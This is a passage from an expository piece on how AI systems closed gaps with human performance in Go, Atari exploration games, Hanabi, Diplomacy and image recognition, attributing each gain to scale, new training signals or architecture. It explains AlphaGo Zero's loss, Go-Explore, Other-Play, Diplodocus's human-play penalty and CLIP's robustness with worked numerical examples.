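Q is the move's average result so far, P is an initial guess at how likely the move is to be good, N is the number of simulations through the position, and n is the number that tried this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. For example, if c = 1 and N = 100, move A with P = 0.5, 79 tries and an average of 0.5 scores 0.56. Move B has P = 0.2, 4 tries and an average of only 0.3, but its larger exploration bonus raises its score to 0.70, so the program tries B next. If three more tries leave B's average unchanged, its score drops to 0.55 and A leads again. Weak moves therefore get a few tries each, and most of the computation goes to the plausible ones.

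Silver and colleagues compared several Go programs in a tournament. GnuGo, which used older search methods, was rated 431. Crazy Stone, the best commercial program using Monte Carlo tree search, was rated 1,929, though it also learned from human games which moves to try. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing quick games from it, but the play in those games is poor, so the evaluations are often wrong.

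### AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and trained neural networks to guide it. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move, on 30 million positions from games between people. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

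The developers trained a value network last, to estimate the winner from the position alone. When they trained it on human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, so the network had memorised whole games. The developers then used 30 million positions from 30 million separate games of self-play, and the errors became 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. At 150 moves a game, the human collection amounted to only about 200,000 games, so it could not have supplied as many independent results.

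During a match, the policy network trained on human games supplied the initial guesses P, and AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. On one machine, the search had a rating of 1,457 without either network. Adding the policy network raised it to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. More hardware also helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 40 search threads added 687 points, while going from 176 to 280 graphics processors in a larger system added only 28.

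AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's estimate, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo's network zeroed in on a few moves and its search counted them out. This is similar to the division of labour Dreyfus described, except that a digital computer did both parts.

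### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. Its single network starts with random parameters and outputs move probabilities p and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

For each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network, with v replacing the quick games. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, from which the program chooses its move. At the end, every position gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then lowers the loss

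l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The last penalises large parameters θ to reduce overfitting, with the constant c set to 0.0001.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term, the cross-entropy, is 1.19, compared with 0.64 if the network had matched the search. If the network estimated the position's value at 0.2 and the player won, the first term, the squared error, is 0.64. Training therefore shifts probability towards the second move and raises the network's value estimate for the position.

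The network's move probabilities, p, are trained to match π, the probabilities produced by the search. π is usually better than the network's first guess because the simulations look ahead. The network learns to predict in one step the result of 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from this better guess and produces the next target. The network also trains on the game results, which keeps the process aimed at winning.

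After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger network then trained for 40 days. The ratings below combine the 2016 and 2017 tournaments. The one program in both had ratings within four points of each other.

| Program | Search during play | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's human-trained policy network | No | Yes | 1,517 |
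| AlphaGo, one machine | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. The effect of human games is less clear from the table. Master used nearly the same learning method as Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so human data did not prevent a program that also used self-play from surpassing people.

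A better comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and a network with the same architecture that the team trained only on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Copying people was a different objective from winning, and getting better at copying did not bring an equal improvement in play.

The two networks used different amounts of compute, though. The three-day run needed about 1.2 trillion network evaluations to generate its games, at 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. That is about 800 evaluations for every position it trained on. Self-play uses computation to produce training data, so the network would have had little to learn from without a great deal of compute.

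Changes in architecture also made the program stronger. A newer type of network trained on the same games added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The developers had also built in the grid of the board and the fact that Go is unchanged by rotation and reflection. Brooks wanted people to count this kind of human contribution.

### Exchanging training compute for search compute

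AlphaGo Zero's network without search was almost as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo searching on many machines, so training can replace search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, where players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

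Over the range where strength was rising, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could use about one-fifteenth as much search and be just as strong. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He suggests the rates are similar because a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for all positions.

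If the rate measured in Hex held in Go, AlphaGo Zero would need roughly 500 times as much training to play as well without its 1,600 simulations per move. That figure is unreliable because a small Hex board is a much simpler problem. However, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similarly smooth gains in Connect Four and Pentago. In all these experiments, the training signal stayed the same while compute grew, so scale predictably improved play once self-play was in place.

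### Separate verdicts for chess and Go

The gap in chess closed mainly through *scale*, in the form of more compute at the time of use. Deep Blue learned little from self-play, and programmers in 1965 would have recognised its kind of evaluation function. Dreyfus was right that chess would take longer than the ten years Simon predicted, since it took forty, but the limit he called a matter of principle was one of computing power. If chess is treated as a model of human thought, it belongs under *redefined task*.

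Go gets two labels, *scale* and *new signal*, with a separate entry for architecture. Fotland was right about brute force combined with the evaluations people could write. Programs then learned to evaluate positions from the results of their own games, which took a great deal of computation. Monte Carlo tree search was an early step in that direction, because it replaced a programmer's opinion of a position with a record of who won quick games played from it. The later programs are far stronger than any professional in ordinary play, but they have blind spots that an opponent can exploit.

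More search alone might eventually have reached professional strength at Go, because Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. Crazy Stone was 979 Elo points behind Fan Hui. If every doubling of compute had added 100 points, it would have needed nearly 900 times as much compute to catch him. AlphaGo's gains fell below 100 points per doubling as its search grew, so the true figure was probably much higher.

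## Why score and self-play were not enough in Montezuma's Revenge, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Go suits self-play for two reasons. Every game has a winner, so even a program that plays at random gets feedback. The opponent is also always trying to win, so AlphaGo Zero could become very hard to beat without learning how people usually play. In the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, a random player almost never scores. In the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, players need each other's help, so a program has to adapt to the habits of whoever it plays with. In all three games, more training on the obvious reward helped little.

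### Too few points to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, 24 on the first level, avoiding skulls and laser gates and collecting keys that open doors. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and a program that never scores has nothing to learn from. Early deep reinforcement learning programs explored mostly by acting at random and did not reliably get out of the first room.

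*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player in Montezuma's Revenge picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. More play would eventually produce some points, but each obstacle multiplies the number of attempts needed. If random play has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each obstacle, it needs about a million attempts to reach points that lie behind two obstacles, and about a billion if they lie behind three. Later programs without a special exploration method did reach about 2,500 points, roughly half the average human score of 4,753.

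Burda and colleagues also rewarded their program for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their method, Random Network Distillation, uses two extra neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains on the screens the program has visited and learns to predict those numbers. The reward at each step is

r = e + i

where e is the reward from the game and i is the squared prediction error, suitably rescaled. Networks predict badly on screens unlike those they have trained on, so a new room gives a large bonus, which shrinks as the program keeps coming back.

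Some earlier bonuses rewarded a program for failing to predict what would happen next. Such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried this kind of bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The test randomly repeated some of the program's actions, so the program could not predict whether its next step would carry it through a doorway. It went back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points. The random network avoids this problem because it always gives the same numbers for the same screen.

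Adding the novelty bonus to the same learning algorithm raised the average score from 2,497 to 8,152. Even a program trained only on the bonus, without the game score, found more than half of the rooms. Most runs lasted about two billion frames, or a year of continuous play. Once the bonus was in place, scale helped modestly. About ten times as many frames raised the average from 7,570 to 10,070.

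The program still planned badly. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the program must give up immediate points by leaving two easy doors shut and save keys for the last two, which it rarely did.

### Go-Explore's archive of places

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, thought that programs were failing to explore because they lost track of promising places. Even a program that remembers a distant room may never get back there if it keeps trying random actions on the way. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats four steps:

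1. Choose a promising place from the archive.
2. Return to it without exploring, by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and keep the better route to places already in it.

Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse picture and treats similar pictures as the same place. The routes it finds work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore uses them as demonstrations to train a neural network, while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions.

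| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the score alone | 2,497 | 0 |
| With the novelty bonus | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with added game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average person | 4,753 | 6,463 |

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are Atari games with very rare rewards. Go-Explore's average score in Montezuma's Revenge was above the human record of 1.2 million when it was given facts such as the player's room and position, which it used to tell places apart.

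Go-Explore changed how the program gathers experience more than it changed the objective. The program still explored by acting at random and tried to maximise the game's score, but it started exploring from better places. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. A standard algorithm never earned that reward in a billion frames. A program with a novelty bonus and Go-Explore's definition of a place never earned it either, although it trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore needed to explore.

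Loading a saved state is a considerable advantage that a robot in a real kitchen would not have. However, the trained network did not use saved states when tested, and another version of Go-Explore learns to travel back to a chosen place instead of loading a saved state.

Matching an average person at Montezuma's Revenge counts as *new signal* because adding a novelty bonus more than tripled the score with the same learning algorithm. Go-Explore needs a separate entry, as a change of architecture would, because it is a better way of collecting experience.

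### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends if the team plays three cards out of order.

Hanabi programs trained by self-play score about 24, partly because they invent codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. This works well with a partner that learned the same code. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 programs separately with one self-play method. The programs averaged 23.97 points with the partners they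 had trained with and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues explain their solution with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine for the higher score. But two strangers cannot agree beforehand on which one, so they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They do much better if they both choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

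Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the new method, maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. If one player's blue may be the other's red, a code that depends on "blue" stops working. Numbers keep their meaning, because the stacks have to go from 1 to 5. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), programs trained with Other-Play tend to hint the number of a card that their partner should play.

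In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score of separately trained programs playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. Another change to the training signal, which had the programs also learn to predict whether each of their cards was playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play. Using both raised it to 22.07. In every case, programs scored about 24 with their original partners, so the self-play score did not show that they played worse with new ones.

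The team then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program, and did better with the Other-Play program on 15 of the 20 decks. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play program and 85% with the self-play program. An earlier hand-written program had averaged about 15 with people, so Other-Play's advantage over self-play is clearer than its advantage over hand-written programs.

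The improvement in playing with strangers belongs under *new signal*. A self-play program that scores 24 out of 25 can gain almost nothing more from its own reward. Larger networks would not obviously have helped either, since with Other-Play alone the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other and more complicated ones did worse. Other-Play needed no human games, only the fact that the colours are interchangeable. But it does not remove every private code, and one program still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

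### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the version without messages, called no-press, players have to guess what a potential ally will do.

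*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. In the full game, where seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, but SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run seems to have found its own way of cooperating.

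The next program, Diplodocus, learned from human games as well as from self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people. It gives each possible move a a probability τ(a). Diplodocus then looks for a strategy π that maximises

u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ)

where u(π) is the expected score and KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy strays from human play. It is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all moves, and it is zero if the strategies are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. For fixed estimates of what each move is worth, the best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

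Suppose people choose a familiar attack 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the program expects scores of 0.20 and 0.30 from them. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e² = 6.65 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, so the program chooses the unusual attack 23% of the time. If λ is 1, it chooses the unusual attack 11% of the time, close to the human rate of 10%. If λ is 0.01, it does so over 99.9% of the time.

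The penalty also affects the estimated scores, because Diplodocus predicts that the other players will stay fairly close to human habits. If the unusual attack needs support that people seldom give, its estimated score falls. Diplodocus used values of λ up to 0.1 to predict other players but usually only 0.0001 to choose its own moves. The smaller value let it depart further from human habits when it found a better move.

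In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, one program played six people in each game, and they did not know which opponent was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each program played only 50 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. A simpler program trained to play well against imitations of people averaged 23%, so any reasonable model of human play may provide much of the benefit.

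These programs had the same architecture, and Diplodocus's training differed from DORA's mainly in the penalty. The label for no-press Diplomacy is therefore *new signal*. Longer training could not replace the penalty, because self-play programs trained without it moved further from human play as training went on.

### Cicero and negotiation

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, added conversation. They further trained a language model of 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. A separate planning program, which also used the penalty for straying from human play, predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation. The program chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote a message to match those moves. Filters then removed many messages that were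 nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league, and its opponents were not told that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

This result does not show that Cicero negotiates as well as people do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games, and Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people to change their planned moves, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other. Players who knew programs were taking part could usually identify them by the end. In games between copies of Cicero, sending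 meaningful messages instead of random ones gained at most about 0.2 supply centres, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

Cicero therefore reached a high human standard at winning, mainly through *new signal*. The gap between AI and human players in persuading people was still open in 2024. Treating the league result as mastery of negotiation would make negotiation a *redefined task*.

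### Would more compute or a pretrained model have been enough?

More compute might eventually have been enough in Montezuma's Revenge, because random play occasionally finds the key. The case for more compute is weaker in games with human partners. The Diplodocus team wrote that self-play cannot guarantee good results with people "even with infinite compute and memory", since there may be many ways to cooperate and people use only some of them. Their clearest example is that a program inventing its own language would almost certainly not invent English. More self-play could therefore make a program better at the wrong thing, and DORA's results support this claim.

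A large language model already knows a lot about human conventions and might not need a special method for each game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on the prompt and the number of players, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. When different models played together, they scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with copies of themselves. Their scores did not collapse as those of the self-play programs did, which suggests that pretraining gave them shared conventions. Extra training on recorded games and ratings of individual moves also helped a model with only 4 billion parameters outscore the much larger GPT-4.1 by 52%.

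*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could play full Diplomacy, with messages, without any training on the game. Larger models generally did better, although between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Each model played against six copies of a small language model, so the scores cannot be compared with Cicero's. Neither study paired the models with people, and both used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

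A language model's ability to explore is harder to judge from a famous game like Montezuma's Revenge, because the model may have read a guide to it. Unfamiliar games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are a fairer test.

Even if a current language model could play all three games well, that would not show that more training on the original rewards would have worked. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which DORA never saw. In a debate about the limits of language models, their success would count as evidence for scale, but in a debate about the limits of self-play, it would also count as evidence for a new training signal, the human writing.

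## Image recognition and its gap with human vision

People had to supply the right answers for image recognition programs because a photograph, unlike a game, has no rules or final score. The largest early effort was ImageNet. More than 25,000 workers labelled its 14 million pictures in 22,000 categories, according to *CLIP*, an OpenAI article announcing a later system. An annual competition began in 2010 with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 of those categories. Its best-known score was the top-five error, the share of test photographs for which a program's five best guesses all missed the correct label.

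### Naming the object in a photograph

Before 2012, the leading programs described pictures with features that researchers had designed by hand. One common feature, SIFT, divides a small patch of the picture into a 4×4 grid and records how strongly brightness changes in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. The programs combined thousands of these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Only the last step, a fairly simple classifier, learned from labels. The winning top-five error in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

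Neural networks that learned their own features had existed since the 1980s, but many vision researchers reasonably doubted that larger ones would do much better. Networks with many layers were slow to train, and most labelled collections held only tens of thousands of pictures, few enough for a large network to memorise.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its top-five error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

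The runner-up had the same competition labels, so labels alone cannot explain the difference. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of ImageNet, but a single network trained only on the competition's pictures had an error of about 18%, still 8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Labels mattered because a network of this size would have memorised a smaller set of labelled pictures. Even with 1.2 million pictures, the team had to add cropped and mirrored copies and randomly switch off parts of the network during training to limit this.

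Graphics chips made the training practical because a convolutional network repeats the same simple arithmetic across the picture. The architecture built in the assumption Brooks pointed to, that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. It also used a simpler type of unit that trained several times faster. Its depth helped too, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered first-guess accuracy by about two percentage points.

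The gap in naming objects closed with scale, though changes in architecture also contributed. The training objective, learning from labels, was already standard before 2012, and the basic network design was more than twenty years old. By 2015, the best top-five error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised on the categories. This comparison was narrow, however, because the categories include about 120 dog breeds, which few people can tell apart, and the test photographs came from the same sources as the training ones.

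### Chairs lying on their sides

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested programs on less typical pictures. They paid 5,982 workers to photograph objects at home, following instructions in a phone app on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. After checking the results, they kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which were also ImageNet categories.

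On those 113 categories, six leading programs from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a strong network, named only 29% of the objects correctly on its first guess. Seven people scored about 95% when Barbu and colleagues asked them which objects were present, a slightly easier question. The programs' accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. Keeping only the favourable conditions restored most of the lost accuracy.

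Barbu and colleagues thought the benefits of more data would eventually level off. They suggested that the next large improvement might come from architectures designed to handle viewpoint, rotation and background.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, then compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Better ImageNet models also tend to do better on unfamiliar photographs, so the team separated the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

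ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same ImageNet score get on the new photographs. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet score 68% on the new photographs. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 points.

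By this measure, new architectures did little beyond raising overall accuracy. Most techniques that protected models against artificial noise or deliberately altered images did not help with natural changes either. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several of the natural test sets, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a close imitation of the original test, the best such model was trained on 300 million additional pictures and lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6, while another model trained on the same pictures showed no gain.

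Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet. Larger subsets raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more images of the same kind probably would not have closed the gap. They concluded that robustness on real photographs would likely require "new algorithmic ideas".

### CLIP and the variety of its pictures

Within a year, OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. During training, CLIP receives a large batch of pictures and captions and has to work out which belong together. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. The loss for picture i is

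Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/t)]

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar picture i's numbers are to caption j's, and t is a small number that magnifies the differences. If t is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 and 0.27 with two others, CLIP gives the right caption a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.35. A matching loss makes each caption pick out its picture. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", so it needs no labelled examples for the test.

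*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper on CLIP, compared it with an ImageNet-trained network that had the same ImageNet accuracy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) gives these scores:

| Test set | ImageNet-trained network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
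| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch, black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a similar ImageNet network had misclassified, so the improvement on ObjectNet is more informative. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the unfamiliar test sets.

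In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP's robustness came from training on captions instead of labels, as it appeared to. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model to match the pictures with their captions and another to predict their ordinary labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

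Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, using 15 million varied Flickr pictures and very little language. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, by having it recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it on labels made by searching the captions for ImageNet category names, which worked for only 11% of the pictures. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar. They also ruled out CLIP's loss and the wording of its test phrases as explanations, and concluded that the variety of the training pictures explained almost all of the robustness.

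The main label for unusual photographs is therefore *scale*, provided the added data are more varied. Captions get a secondary *new signal* label because they made varied data easy to use, since nobody had to fit 400 million pictures into a fixed list of categories. Barbu and colleagues were right that enlarging the usual datasets would not be enough, but most of the improvement did not require an architecture that handles rotation or viewpoint explicitly. CLIP's 72.3% on ObjectNet was still well below the human score, so in 2021 the gap had narrowed but not closed.

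### A cat with an elephant's skin

Even when a program gives the right name, it may rely on different evidence than a person would. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) uses pictures made so that shape and texture conflict. One has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

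The usual measure is shape bias, the percentage of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored about 96% and ResNet-50 about 22%. Training on ImageNet's labels did little to make the network use shape, since an animal's fur or skin is often enough to identify it.

Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which a program had repainted every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines survived, but the textures no longer helped to predict the label. Shape bias rose to about 81%. The labels and the loss had not changed, so this was not strictly a new training signal, but with the altered pictures the same signal rewarded relying on shape instead of texture.

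Larger models later made a similar shift toward shape without training on repainted pictures. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer more than five times as large as the previous largest. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The best version had a shape bias of about 87%, which closed most of the gap between ResNet-50 and people. It had also trained on billions of labelled pictures, so its parameter count may not explain all of the improvement.

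Making models that combine vision and language larger does not seem to be enough to increase their shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no consistent relationship between shape bias and the size of a model's language component. The largest models did not have the highest shape bias, and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, had one of the lowest.

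Most of the improvement in texture bias counts as *scale*, although a far smaller network trained on repainted pictures did nearly as well. Ordinary ImageNet training did teach the wrong thing, as a critic might have said in 2018, but this was not true of all training on labels.

### Which of three things is the odd one out?

Scaling up models helped much less with matching human judgments of how alike two things are. Shown a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

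In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million human answers to odd-one-out questions covering 1,854 kinds of object. For each set of three pictures, they compared the lists of numbers a network produced, one list per picture, and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. Even a perfect model could match only about 67% of the answers, because people disagree about many of the questions.

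A network's ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.099), and its number of parameters did not predict it at all. Agreement was about the same across architectures trained on the same objective, but varied considerably across objectives when the architecture was held fixed. Among networks trained without labels, those trained to push the representations of different pictures apart agreed with people more than those trained only to pull the representations of altered copies of one picture together, even though the second group was more accurate on ImageNet.

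Larger and more varied training sets also helped, up to a point. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human answers to fit a simple adjustment to each network's numbers, then tested it on other pictures. The models trained on the largest collections all scored between 60% and 61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned pictures. They suspected that even larger collections would not close the gap and that networks might need additional kinds of supervision.

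Other results complicate the finding about size. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 sets of network features predicted people's choices as they learned new tasks, and found that large model size was among the factors that helped. Large published models often have more training data too, so this comparison may not isolate size. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) adds support for the importance of the objective. It reports that an AlexNet-style network trained to sort pictures into 64 broad classes matched human similarity judgements better than one trained on 1,000 classes. Fine labels reward a network for separating two breeds of terrier, but give it no particular reason to represent terriers as more similar to fish than to furniture.

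The follow-up study trained for human judgements directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, could not simply retrain large models on the human answers, because those covered too few pictures and the models would have memorised them. They worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a small adjustment to a strong captioned-picture model so that it imitated human answers, including how divided people were.
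2. This "teacher" answered 10 million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet pictures.
3. Other vision models then trained on the teacher's answers.

The loss in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Diplodocus used to stay close to human play. If the teacher gives the starfish, cat and fox probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% of being the odd one out, and a student gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, the loss is 0.53.

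The researchers collected new human judgements to test the results. The last column of the table shows how often people agreed with each other.

| Kind of question | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one category, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

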